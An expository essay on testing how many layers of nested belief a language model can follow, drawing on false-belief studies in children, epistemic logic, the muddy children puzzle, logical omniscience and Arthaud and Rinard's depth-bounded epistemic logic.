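# Measuring how many levels of nested belief a language model can track

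## Nested belief, modal depth and the assumption of perfect reasoners

A belief is nested when it contains another belief, as when Amy thinks that Ben thinks the cake is in the kitchen. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others theory of mind, and they have studied at what age children acquire it and how many layers adults can follow. Logicians study the same mental states with epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about who knows what, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in a 1962 book. In standard epistemic logic an agent can handle any number of layers, but psychologists find that people can follow only a few. Researchers who want to know how many layers a language model can track take most of their stories from psychology and most of their definitions from logic.

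### The false-belief test

Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the best-known test of theory of mind in 1985. In it, Sally puts a marble in one place and leaves, and then Anne moves it. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who names the first place attributes to Sally a belief that the child knows is false. Most three-year-olds name the marble's real location.

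The order of a question is the number of characters' beliefs nested in its wording, not counting the beliefs of the person who answers. "Where is the marble?" has order zero. "Where will Sally look?" has order one, because the answer depends on where Sally thinks the marble is.

A second-order story needs one more misunderstanding. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes a version in which Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. His sister Ayla, who got none, moves it to the toy box. Murat sees her do it as he passes the window, but she does not notice him. The question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the drawer, although Murat knows it is in the toy box.

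This story cannot distinguish a child who thinks only about Murat's belief from one who simply reports where the chocolate is, because both answer "the toy box". Arslan and colleagues therefore used a longer version, in which the mother later finds the chocolate and moves it to the TV stand while both children are out. Each order then has its own answer: the TV stand for order zero, the toy box for order one and the drawer for order two. When 72 children aged five and six heard such stories, only 17% of their answers were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were one order too low and 29% gave the real location. Two earlier studies had disagreed about how often children report the real location. One found that none did and the other that most did, so the pattern of errors may vary with age and with the story. The design is still useful because a wrong answer shows which order the child reached.

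The literature is fairly consistent about the ages at which children pass these tests. In the studies that Arslan and colleagues review, children begin to pass first-order tests at about four and second-order tests one to three years later. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence for Impaired Cognitive Theory of Mind* gives the usual ages as three to four for first-order tests and about six for second-order tests. In the *Mental files theory of mind* experiment, the mean age was 51 months for children who failed both kinds of question, 67 months for those who passed only the first-order question, and 74 months for those who passed both. The groups' ages overlapped considerably, with standard deviations of eight to eleven months.

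### Writing nested knowledge down

Logicians write Kₐ p for "agent a knows that p", where p is some plain fact. Here K₁ stands for Amy's knowledge and K₂ for Ben's, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". A knowledge operator can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains an operator, so K₁K₂ p means that Amy knows that Ben knows that p. *Reasoning About Knowledge*, the standard textbook by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), gives the example K₁K₂ p ∧ ¬K₂K₁K₂ p, which means that Amy knows that Ben knows that p, but Ben does not know that she knows this.

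The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of such operators nested inside one another. Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, define it clause by clause:

- A plain fact has depth 0.
- ¬φ has the same depth as φ.
- φ ∧ ψ has the depth of whichever part is deeper.
- Kₐ φ has the depth of φ plus one.

Under these clauses, K₁ p ∧ K₂ p has depth 1 because neither operator is nested inside the other. In the textbook example, the left half has depth 2 and the right half has depth 3, so the whole formula has depth 3.

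A harder case, which Fagin and colleagues take from the Watergate affair, is a sentence about McCord's burglary of an office: Dean is unsure whether Nixon knows that Dean knows that Nixon knows about it. Not knowing whether something is so means considering both answers possible. With Dean as agent 1, Nixon as agent 2 and p for the burglary, the sentence becomes

¬K₁¬(K₂K₁K₂ p) ∧ ¬K₁¬(¬K₂K₁K₂ p).

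The formula contains eight operators, four in each half, and its depth is 4. According to the textbook, most people quickly lose track of sentences like this one.

The order of a question equals the depth of the statement that answers it. To answer the question about Ayla and Murat, a child has to complete the statement "Ayla believes that Murat believes that the chocolate is in …", which has depth 2, and the question is second-order. Counting the child as well would add one to every such figure.

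### Possible worlds

Logicians use a possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model, to decide whether a formula is true. The model is a set of worlds, or ways things could be, with links for each agent between the worlds that agent cannot tell apart. A small example from Fagin and colleagues has two agents, three worlds and one fact, p, which is that it is sunny in San Francisco. To give the example a story, suppose Ben is there and can see the weather, while Amy is elsewhere and may or may not have heard the forecast.

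| World | Is it sunny? | Worlds Amy considers possible | Worlds Ben considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | yes | s, t | s, u |
| t | no | s, t | t |
| u | yes | u | s, u |

In world s it is sunny and Amy has not heard. In world u it is also sunny, but she has heard. Ben cannot tell the two worlds apart.

The truth condition for knowledge is that Kₐ φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at every world that a considers possible from there. Take s as the actual world:

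- K₂ p is true. Ben considers s and u possible, and it is sunny in both.
- K₁ p is false, since Amy considers t possible, where it is not sunny.
- K₁(K₂ p ∨ K₂¬p) is true. In s Ben knows that it is sunny, and in t he knows that it is not, so Amy knows that Ben knows the weather without knowing it herself.
- K₂¬K₁ p is false. Ben considers u possible, and in u Amy does know that it is sunny.

Each operator adds one more link to follow. To check the last formula, we follow Ben's link from s to u, then follow Amy's links from u to see what she considers possible there. A formula of depth 3 can require a path of three links.

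Worlds s and u have the same weather, but they must stay separate because they differ in what Amy knows, which is what Ben is uncertain about. For this reason, models of nested knowledge often need several worlds in which the same basic facts hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out that no finite number of worlds fixed in advance can accommodate every nested statement.

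### Knowledge and belief

In the weather model, every world has a link to itself, every link runs in both directions, and any world an agent can reach in two steps she can also reach in one. Logicians call the resulting logic of knowledge S5. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true. Because every world links to itself, the actual world is always among those she considers possible, so a fact that holds in all of them also holds in the actual one. If she knows something, she also knows that she knows it (positive introspection), and if she does not know something, she knows that she does not (negative introspection).

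S5 therefore cannot describe Sally, who is wrong about the marble. Belief needs a weaker logic, usually KD45, with the operator B in place of K. In KD45, a world no longer has to link to itself, but it must link to at least one world, which keeps the agent from believing a contradiction. Both kinds of introspection remain. In a model of Sally's situation, the marble is in its new place in the actual world, and her only link from there leads to a world where the marble is still where she left it. She therefore believes something false, and the truth condition is unchanged. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, chose KD45 for this reason, while acknowledging that it idealises its agents.

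Philosophers dispute parts of both systems. Hintikka rejected negative introspection for knowledge, and Timothy Williamson has argued against positive introspection. For someone writing a test, the practical difference between knowledge and belief is that only knowledge has to be true. A reader can infer where the cake is from "Ben knows that the cake is in the kitchen" but not from "Ben thinks that the cake is in the kitchen."

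### Common knowledge and the muddy children

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each believes that nobody else does. If one of them says so aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The example separates mutual knowledge, which the students already had, from common knowledge, which the remark created.

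If E p means "everyone knows that p", then E E p has depth 2, E E E p has depth 3, and common knowledge requires the whole infinite series. No finite depth is enough, because a group can have the first hundred levels and lack the next one. Logicians therefore add a separate operator for common knowledge. In a possible-worlds model, p is common knowledge at a world when p holds at every world reachable from it by any chain of links, regardless of which agents the links belong to. In the weather example, it is common knowledge that Ben knows whether it is sunny, since he knows this in all three worlds. It is not common knowledge that it is sunny, because a chain of links leads to t, where it is not sunny.

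The muddy children puzzle shows how a public statement changes layers of nested belief. Amy and Ben both have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." Then he asks whether either of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both answer "No" at the same moment. He asks again, and both answer "Yes".

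There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of muddy and clean foreheads. Amy cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in her own forehead, and the same goes for Ben. Let m be the statement that at least one child is muddy.

| Moment | Worlds left (Amy, Ben) | What Amy knows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | muddy–muddy, muddy–clean, clean–muddy, clean–clean | m, but not that Ben knows m |
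| After his statement | muddy–muddy, muddy–clean, clean–muddy | that Ben knows m |
| After both say "No" | muddy–muddy | that she is muddy |

Before the father speaks, Amy knows m, because she can see the mud on Ben. But she considers it possible that she is clean. In that case Ben would see a clean forehead and could not rule out that both are clean. So K₁ m is true and K₁K₂ m is false.

The father's statement is a public announcement, meaning that everyone hears it and everyone knows that everyone hears it. It removes the worlds where the statement is false, in this case the clean–clean world. Neither child has learned a new fact about the mud, but K₁K₂ m is now true, as is every deeper formula of the same kind.

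The children's first answers serve as a second announcement, that neither of them knows whether they are muddy. If Amy were clean, Ben would have seen this, concluded that he was muddy and said "Yes". His "No" therefore rules out the world in which only he is muddy, and Amy's "No" likewise rules out the world in which only she is. In the one remaining world, both are muddy. Once the children have heard each other's answers, they both know this, so the statement "neither of us knows" is no longer true.

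The father's announcement has to be public. If he had told each child the same thing in private, Amy would still have considered it possible that Ben did not know m. If he had only asked his question, both children would have answered "No" in all four worlds, and repeating the question would never have ruled any of them out. With more muddy children, the argument takes more rounds and needs more deeply nested knowledge. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) turned puzzles of this kind into written questions for language models.

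To reach her conclusion, Amy also has to know that Ben can see her, that he heard their father, that he tells the truth, and that he would have worked out the answer if she had been clean. If she thinks he might be too slow to work it out, she can't conclude anything from his "No".

### Logical omniscience

The possible-worlds model builds in the last of these assumptions for every agent. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. More exactly, if an agent knows every formula in a set Γ, and A follows logically from Γ, then the agent knows A. When Γ is empty, this means that the agent knows every truth of logic. The assumption follows from the truth condition in three steps:

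1. If a knows every formula in Γ, then all of Γ is true at every world that a considers possible.
2. If A follows from Γ, then A is true at every world where all of Γ is true.
3. So A is true at every world that a considers possible, and by the truth condition a knows A.

None of these steps uses any property of the links, so the result holds in S5, KD45 and any other logic with the same truth condition.

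The assumption of perfect reasoners is plainly wrong as a description of people. It implies that anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, collect early complaints, among them the philosopher Max Hocutt's remark that real people are "logically obtuse". They also quote Robert Stalnaker's stronger objection that computation makes no sense as an activity of an agent who already knows all the consequences. The usual defence is to read "a knows that p" as "p follows from a's information". This reading is reasonable for the muddy children puzzle, which stipulates that the children are perfect reasoners, and several later logics keep it for implicit knowledge while adding a stricter notion for what an agent has actually worked out. The reading does not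 help with a test, because, as Fagin and colleagues note about the puzzle, a child who has enough information but cannot work out what follows from it will not answer "Yes".

Unlimited nesting comes from the same source. "It is sunny or it is not sunny" is true at every world, so Amy knows it at every world. "Amy knows that it is sunny or not" is then also true at every world, so Ben knows that, and Amy knows that Ben knows it. Each round adds one to the modal depth, and nothing in the truth condition stops the process. In S5, Amy's knowing an ordinary fact is enough to start it, since positive introspection takes her from K₁ p to K₁K₁ p and onwards. Arthaud and Rinard therefore treat reasoning to unbounded modal depth as one manifestation of logical omniscience. It can fail separately from the others, since an agent might draw every consequence of plain facts and still fail to follow a third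 layer of "knows".

It is useful to look for that point in a language model because people now use such models for many tasks that involve nested belief. In dialogue, when Ann asks Bob what he thought of "the movie", she has to know that he knows which one she means. In a negotiation over a used car, the seller considers what the buyer knows about its value, and the buyer considers what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge. To coordinate, two people who lose each other in a department store will each go where they expect the other to expect them. Deceiving someone and detecting deception also require reasoning about nested belief. Arslan and colleagues describe a child who secretly eats forbidden chocolates and then tells his mother that he does not like the ones with nuts, having failed to consider what she will conclude about what he knows. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and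 colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models by asking for direct answers to questions in which every layer of belief depended on a different event in the story. Mean accuracy fell from 73.5% with one layer to 20.0% with four.

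## Deciding which limit on reasoning to measure

A language model that gets a fourth-order question wrong may have failed to track the fourth level of belief, but it may also have lost one of the story's facts or missed an ordinary inference unrelated to anyone's beliefs. The wrong answer looks the same in each case, so a tester has to decide in advance which limit to measure and design the questions around it. Most of the candidate limits come from logicians, who have tried to drop the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows (logical omniscience). Each attempt limits the reasoner in a different way.

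A small example brings out the differences. Ben knows three things:

- p: the eggs have run out.
- q: today is Sunday.
- p ∧ q → r: if the eggs have run out and today is Sunday, there will be no cake.

It follows that there will be no cake (r). In standard epistemic logic, Ben knows r if he knows the other three statements. Most of the approaches below allow Ben to know those three without knowing r.

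### What the agent considers and how it reasons

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic keeps the possible worlds and gives each world w a set A(w) of sentences that the agent is aware of. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* defines K φ as true at w exactly when φ is true at every world the agent considers possible and φ belongs to A(w). Suppose r is the sentence "there will be no cake", and r is true at every world Ben considers possible. If he has not thought about cake, r is not in his set, so he does not know r. Asking him "Will there be cake?" may be enough to add r to the set.

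In awareness logic, the awareness set A(w) can contain any sentences. A set with exactly the sentences of modal depth two or less would reproduce a depth bound, but it would not explain why the agent stops at two. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, object to awareness logic because it does not connect the awareness set to the agent's resources.

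A recent related approach filters by topic. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could have views on avoiding war with France but not on avoiding nuclear war, because he had no grasp of that topic. In their system, a sentence about an agent's ignorance has the same topic as the sentence the agent is ignorant of. Adding layers therefore never takes the agent outside the topics it grasps, so a limit on topics alone could not appear as a limit on nesting.

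Kurt Konolige's deduction model limits the rules. Each agent has some initial beliefs and a set of inference rules, and it believes exactly what those rules yield from those beliefs. Ben needs two rules to reach r. Conjunction introduction takes him from p and q to p ∧ q, and modus ponens takes him from p ∧ q and p ∧ q → r to r. If he lacks the first rule, he never gets to use the second. If he has both, he believes r, along with everything else the two rules yield, however long the derivation. The model leaves out the time and memory this would take, as Alechina and colleagues point out. The logician Ho Ngoc Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, classes it for a similar reason as a model of implicit belief, since the agent still has to do the deriving before it can act on the result. (Other logicians cite him as Duc.)

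Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge, in which the agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". K φ is true exactly when the procedure returns "Yes" for φ. Suppose Ben's procedure is given r, looks through his stored sentences and tries modus ponens once. It finds p ∧ q → r, but p ∧ q is not stored, so it returns "?". A procedure that first formed conjunctions would return "Yes". The definition doesn't require the procedure to be a good one. Halpern and Pucella call it sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences true at every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences false at one or more of them. An unsound procedure could return "Yes" to every sentence about missing cake and be right in this case by luck.

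The impossible-worlds approach, which goes back to Veikko Rantala, changes the worlds instead of the agent. Ben may consider possible a world that breaks the laws of logic, where p, q and p ∧ q → r are all true and r is not. The sentences true at such a world are simply those on a list attached to it. Since Ben considers this world possible, he does not know r. The approach can describe almost any failure, but a tester can't tell from it alone which resource ran out, and so has little to manipulate.

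### Steps, time and memory

Several logicians have tried to model an agent that reasons competently but needs time to do it. In Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis's step logic, beliefs carry a time index and each application of a rule takes one unit of time. Duc puts the time into the knowledge operator, so that Kᵢˣ φ means that agent i, if asked about φ, can reliably work out the answer "yes" within x units of time. If each inference takes Ben one unit and the three premises are already in his mind, he knows r within two units but not within one.

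Duc's basic logic has three main principles. An agent that can derive something in x units of time can also derive it when it has longer. If the agent can derive φ and φ → ψ, each in some finite time, it can also derive ψ in some finite time. And the agent can eventually derive every theorem of the logic. Explicit knowledge is what the agent can derive in zero units, and implicit knowledge is what it can derive in some finite number of units. Duc uses complexity theory to estimate how large x has to be. If a class of questions of length l takes f(l) steps to answer, agent i should need at most cᵢ f(l) units, where cᵢ reflects its speed. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, credit Duc with bringing complexity into the subject, but note that the project remained unfinished, with no convenient semantics and no proof that a computer can always decide what follows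 in the logic.

Later work models the individual reasoning steps. Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, presents a logic in which an agent's knowledge changes as it reasons, so that the agent is moderately competent without being omniscient. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, builds on this with two systems, one that treats steps as moves between worlds and another that uses impossible worlds and tracks the resources used. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021), the agent can take a step only if it has enough cognitive resources left. Ben might have enough for the conjunction but not for modus ponens.

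The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, sort beliefs into levels, where level k contains what the agent can reach with k rounds of resolution. Resolution is a rule that combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". Ben's conditional becomes "not p, or not q, or r". The first round removes either "not p" or "not q" and the second removes the other, so Ben believes r at level 2. Klassen and colleagues' levels count how deeply the agent has to nest reasoning by cases. Simple chains don't raise the level, so Ben believes r at level 0.

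The definitions also disagree about whether one argument is harder than another. Suppose Ben knows instead that the eggs or the flour have run out, and that if either has run out there will be no cake. Now he has to consider the two cases separately. The conclusion moves up to level 1 under Klassen and colleagues' definition but stays at level 2 under Lakemeyer and Levesque's. A tester who wants to claim that two questions need the same number of steps has to name the system used to count them.

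Memory is a separate limit. *Verifying time, memory and communication bounds in systems of reasoning agents* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2008) measures it as the number of formulas an agent has to hold at once. One of the paper's illustrations has the same form as the cake example. Ben can read a premise into working memory or infer something from what is there, and a new formula may overwrite an old one.

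| Operation | What Ben holds in working memory |
|---|---|
| Start | nothing |
| Read | p |
| Read | p, q |
| Infer | p, p ∧ q |
| Read | p ∧ q, p ∧ q → r |
| Infer | p ∧ q, r |

The derivation passes through six states and never needs room for more than two formulas. If Ben had room for only one, he could not finish it however long he had, because each inference needs two formulas at once.

On harder problems, an agent can make up for having less memory by taking more steps. Alechina and colleagues give a case with seven premises in which an agent with room for four formulas needs 14 steps. An agent with room for three needs 17, because it has to overwrite an intermediate result and derive it again. Help from another agent can reduce both the memory and the time each agent needs. In another example from Alechina and colleagues, a single agent using resolution needs eight states and room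 for three formulas, while two agents, each with room for two, finish in six states after exchanging one message. A test of memory therefore has to control the time available and any outside help. For a language model, that includes whether it may write notes before it answers.

### Proof size

Artemov and Kuznets think that most of these approaches leave out the size of the reasoning task, and they illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and chess. A logically omniscient player would never lose at either game if a non-losing strategy exists. In practice, many adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows how to do so at chess. Awareness sets, impossible worlds and unrestricted algorithms only allow or deny knowledge of a sentence. They can describe a player who knows the strategy for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, but they don't represent the difference in size between the two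 tasks.

Their own proposed test applies to a whole logic. It compares the length of each valid statement in that logic of the form "the agent knows F" with the difficulty of proving F.

- A logic passes the weak test if F always has a proof whose length is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the knowledge statement.
- It passes the strong test if a deterministic algorithm can also construct such a proof from the knowledge statement in polynomial time.

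The usual epistemic logics fail both tests, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. In these logics, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so it contains no information about how to prove F. If F always had a short proof, every tautology of ordinary propositional logic would have one, and the complexity classes NP and co-NP would be equal, which most computer scientists doubt. Passing the strong test would require P = NP.

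Artemov and Kuznets look for the remedy in justification logic, where a knowledge statement can include a record of the reasoning behind it. They compare Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement alone didn't help anyone prove it, with the computer proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which contains enough detail for another computer to check.

The cake example has a very short proof, so it cannot show this limit. The limit appears only across a family of problems, in how performance falls as the problems get larger.

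### Nesting depth

None of the limits so far involves nested belief, and neither does r. In the example, Ben can know that there will be no cake even if his depth bound is 0. But "Ben knows r" has depth 1, so Amy can know it only if her depth bound is at least 1.

Mamoru Kaneko and Nobu-Yuki Suzuki developed a logic of this kind for game theory, called the logic of shallow depths. It specifies a set of permitted chains of agents. A formula may contain "Amy believes that Ben believes that Carol believes …" only if the chain Amy-Ben-Carol is in the set. Agents can draw inferences about one another only along chains in a subset of this set. The logic thus distinguishes being able to entertain a nested belief from being able to reason with it. It also allows uneven limits, so Amy might be able to follow Ben's view of Carol but not Carol's view of Ben.

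J. Jude Kline applied this logic to the muddy children puzzle with three children, to find the smallest sets of chains with which the children can still solve it. This replaces the general question of how deeply people reason with the specific question of which nested beliefs a puzzle requires. Arthaud and Rinard's depth-bounded epistemic logic gives each agent a numerical depth instead of a list of chains.

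### Different limits, the same answers

Different limits on reasoning often produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers. Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches: awareness, algorithmic knowledge, impossible worlds, and the syntactic approach, which lists the sentences that the agent knows at each world. They start from an earlier theorem that, for any finite set of sentences and any consistent set of facts, each approach has a model in which the facts hold and the agent knows exactly those sentences. So all four can describe Ben as knowing p, q and p ∧ q → r but not r, or as knowing only contradictions.

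The proof depends on an awareness model in which the agent considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true at all the worlds it considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows. The proof also depends on an impossible-worlds model in which the agent considers only one world possible, an impossible world whose list contains exactly the chosen sentences.

If the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world, awareness logic and the impossible-worlds approach give different results. Under either approach, she can no longer know both p and ¬p, since no logically possible world makes both true. But with impossible worlds, an agent who knows that she knows φ must also know φ, while in awareness logic she might be aware of the sentence "I know φ" without being aware of φ. The two approaches agree again if every world the agent might be in is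 also one she considers possible, as in S5. None of these conditions affect the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, which don't use worlds to determine what the agent knows.

Awareness logic and impossible worlds differ more once probabilities are added. In awareness logic, two logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability, whether or not the agent has noticed that they are equivalent, and the probabilities of φ and ¬φ sum to 1. With impossible worlds, they can sum to more or less than 1. If the probabilities represent the agent's own confidence, only impossible worlds can model someone who would give different odds on two versions of the same claim.

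These results concern a single agent, but they are a reason for caution when testing language models. A list of questions that a model got right and wrong will usually fit several explanations, and adding more questions of the same kind may not rule any of them out. The tester learns more by changing the conditions and seeing which change makes the errors go away. Asking for degrees of confidence also helps, because "yes" and "no" leave that information out.

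### Does depth track difficulty?

A tester who chooses to measure nesting depth still has to address an objection from Duc. In *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, he considers how logicians might pick out the "obvious" truths that any rational agent should know. They could admit only truths with short proofs, only sentences of small modal depth, or only conclusions built from parts of the premises. Duc rejects all three suggestions. Proof length depends on the proof system, as the two ways of counting Ben's steps illustrate. Many theorems of depth 1 are far from obvious, even when they also meet the third condition.

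For example, putting "Ben knows that" in front of a tautology of propositional logic with a thousand variables gives a theorem of standard epistemic logic with depth 1, but no person could recognise it as one. Duc would let agents keep all their rules but limit how often they can apply them. He worries that taking rules away instead would replace the omniscient agent with one that cannot draw even the simplest conclusions.

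The objection is sound, and it rules out depth as a general measure of difficulty. It does not prevent anyone from measuring depth. A tester can compare questions that differ in nesting while the amount of ordinary inference stays the same. Three questions based on the cake example show how this would work:

1. Ben learns p, q and the conditional. Does he think there will be cake? (Order one, two inferences.)
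2. Amy sees Ben learn all three. Does Amy think that Ben thinks there will be cake? (Order two, the same two inferences.)
3. Ben also learns that guests are coming, and that if guests are coming and there is no cake, his father will buy biscuits. Does Ben think his father will buy biscuits? (Order one, four inferences.)

If a model does well on questions like the first and third but badly on ones like the second, the extra layer is the likely cause. If it also does badly on questions like the third, the tester has probably found a limit on inference. The results from You and colleagues do not show which limit applies to leading models, because each added layer also gave the model one more event to track.

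Lakemeyer and Levesque give a formal logic in which an agent can nest beliefs about its own beliefs without extra inference. If the agent believes something at level k, it also believes at level k that it believes it, and so on for any number of layers. The agent does need extra inference to find out what more effort would reveal. If it does not believe φ at level k, then at level k it has no belief either way about whether it would come to believe φ at level k + 1.

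The logic covers only an agent's beliefs about itself, but it suggests that nested questions should not use the same character twice in a row. Repeating "Amy thinks" in "Amy thinks that Amy thinks" adds one to the modal depth but may not require any more reasoning.

Working out what another person believes is itself a reasoning step, and Solaki treats it as one, alongside inference and introspection. The total number of steps may therefore never be fully constant as levels of belief are added. A test of nesting is meant to measure the steps spent working out beliefs, so the tester only has to keep the number of other steps from growing with them.

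### When one limited reasoner models another

Question 2 has a further problem. Its answer depends on whether Ben actually draws the conclusion, and Amy may be wrong about that even if she knows everything he has learned.

Alechina and colleagues found this problem when they built a logic in which limited agents reason about each other. Each agent has limits on the number of formulas it can hold, the number of messages it can copy from others, and the depth to which it can nest beliefs. At each step it can read a premise, apply resolution, copy a formula from another agent, erase a formula or do nothing. It can also apply resolution to the beliefs it attributes to another agent. If Amy believes that Ben believes two formulas that resolution can combine, she may conclude that Ben will believe the result at the next step.

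Suppose Ben has room for two formulas and currently holds p and "not p, or not q, or r". Resolution combines these into "not q, or r". Amy knows what he holds and that he uses resolution, so she concludes that he will believe "not q, or r" next. But Ben uses his next step to read q instead, and overwrites p to make room. Amy now has a false belief about him, although she began with true beliefs about what he held and applied the rule correctly. Waiting does not reliably fix this, because even if Ben derives the formula later, he may have overwritten it by the time Amy relies on it.

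Some standard principles of belief also cause problems in this setting. The logic has no negative introspection, because an agent could notice that φ is not among its current beliefs, conclude that it does not believe φ, and then derive φ from its other beliefs a moment later. By positive introspection, it would then conclude that it does believe φ, contradicting itself without having started from a contradictory premise.

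Alechina and colleagues propose adding reasoning strategies to the logic. A strategy determines which available step an agent takes next, for example by ranking formulas in order of preference. If Amy knows that Ben always draws an available inference before he reads anything new, she can correctly follow his reasoning step by step. But she has to know Ben's strategy to do this, and her beliefs about his beliefs take up space in her own limited memory, so a memory limit can be mistaken for a limit on how many levels of belief she can track.

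The same problem affects a test's answer key. If a language model answers that Amy does not think Ben has worked it out, it may have failed to follow the second layer, or it may have treated Ben as an ordinary person who might not work it out. One remedy is to state that all the characters reason perfectly, as the muddy children puzzle does. Another is to ask only about beliefs that come directly from what the characters saw or heard, as in the story of Sally and the marble, where nobody has to predict a chain of inferences.

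### Isolating each limit

To measure each limit, a tester can change one feature of the questions or of how the model is run, while holding constant the features that would bring in another limit.

| Limit | What to vary | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether the story or question mentions the sentence the answer turns on | The facts and the inferences needed |
| Rules | Which rule the answer needs, such as conjunction introduction or modus ponens | The number of steps |
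| Algorithm | How the model works, such as answering directly or writing out its reasoning | The questions |
| Steps or time | The length of the chain of inferences, or how much the model may write first | The order, and the number of facts needed at once |
| Proof size | Whether the model receives a proof to check or only the statement, across problems of growing size | The statements |
| Memory | The number of facts needed at once | The order and the number of steps |
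| Nesting depth | The number of nested beliefs, with no character twice in a row | The story and the other inferences |

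## A logic for agents that can only reason to a fixed depth

To measure nesting depth, a tester needs to know what a reasoner that stops at, say, two layers should get right and wrong. Arthaud and Rinard's depth-bounded epistemic logic specifies this exactly. It keeps the possible worlds of standard epistemic logic and the links between them, and assigns each agent a depth that limits which formulas the agent can know.

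### Depth as a condition on knowledge

A model in this logic assigns each agent a whole number at each world, written d(a, s) for agent a at world s. Two new kinds of basic sentence, called depth atoms, describe these numbers:

- Eₐ(n) means that agent a has depth exactly n.
- Pₐ(n) means that agent a has depth at least n.

Like "it is sunny", a depth atom is a plain fact with modal depth 0. If md(φ) stands for the modal depth of φ, then Kₐ φ is true at a world s when two conditions hold:

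1. Agent a has depth at least md(φ) at s.
2. φ is true at every world that a cannot tell apart from s.

Condition 2 alone is the standard truth condition. Arthaud and Rinard keep it as a separate operator, K∞ₐ, for what agent a would know with unlimited depth. Kₐ φ is then equivalent to Pₐ(md(φ)) ∧ K∞ₐ φ.

In the weather example, Amy does not know whether it is sunny, but she knows that Ben knows. If we give her depth 0, she loses this knowledge, because "Ben knows whether it is sunny" has depth 1. She does not come to believe the opposite, since "Ben does not know whether it is sunny" also has depth 1. In standard epistemic logic, an agent who does not know φ must consider some world possible where φ is false. This no longer holds for Amy, because her links have not changed and Ben still knows the weather in every world she considers possible. When a statement exceeds an agent's depth, the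 agent does not know it, and the logic does not specify what the agent would answer if it had to guess.

The condition counts only the operators inside the agent's own "knows", so a respondent with a depth bound of 2 can answer second-order questions but not third-order ones.

Because depth can differ between worlds, agents can be uncertain about it. The formula K₁(P₂(5) → K₂ p) means that Amy knows that if Ben has depth at least 5, he knows p. She may not know whether he has that depth. She may also be unsure of her own depth, since the logic does not require agents to know it. Kaneko and Suzuki's fixed set of permitted chains does not allow this kind of uncertainty. Alechina and colleagues gave all their agents the same bound and left reasoning about bounds as an open problem.

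### What changes in the axioms

Most of S5 survives with an added condition on depth.

| Principle | In S5 | With bounded depth |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | (Kₐ φ ∧ Kₐ(φ → ψ)) → Kₐ ψ | unchanged |
| Truth | Kₐ φ → φ | unchanged |
| Positive introspection | Kₐ φ → Kₐ Kₐ φ | (Kₐ φ ∧ Pₐ(md(φ)+1)) → Kₐ(Pₐ(md(φ)) → Kₐ φ) |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kₐ φ → Kₐ ¬Kₐ φ | (¬Kₐ φ ∧ Pₐ(md(φ)+1)) → Kₐ ¬Kₐ φ |
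| Necessitation | from a theorem φ, infer Kₐ φ | from a theorem φ, infer Pₐ(md(φ)) → Kₐ φ |

Deduction needs no depth condition because φ → ψ is always at least as deep as ψ, so an agent deep enough to know φ → ψ is also deep enough to know ψ.

By necessitation, even an agent with depth 0 knows every tautology of propositional logic, including Duc's examples with a thousand variables. The logic removes logical omniscience only for formulas whose depth exceeds the agent's bound.

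An agent's depth also limits her introspection. If Amy has depth 2 and knows p, she knows that she knows it, and she knows that she knows that she knows it, but she cannot add another layer. The extra clause in positive introspection covers an agent who is unsure of her own depth. Amy may know φ and still consider a world possible where she is too shallow to know it. In that case, she can know only that she knows φ if she is deep enough. Negative introspection needs no such clause, because being shallower could only add to the things she does not know.

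The remaining axioms govern the depth atoms. An agent with depth at least n also has depth at least n − 1, no agent has two depths at once, and an agent who knows φ has depth at least md(φ). Arthaud and Rinard prove that the full list of axioms is sound and complete, meaning it yields exactly the formulas true at every world of every model of this kind.

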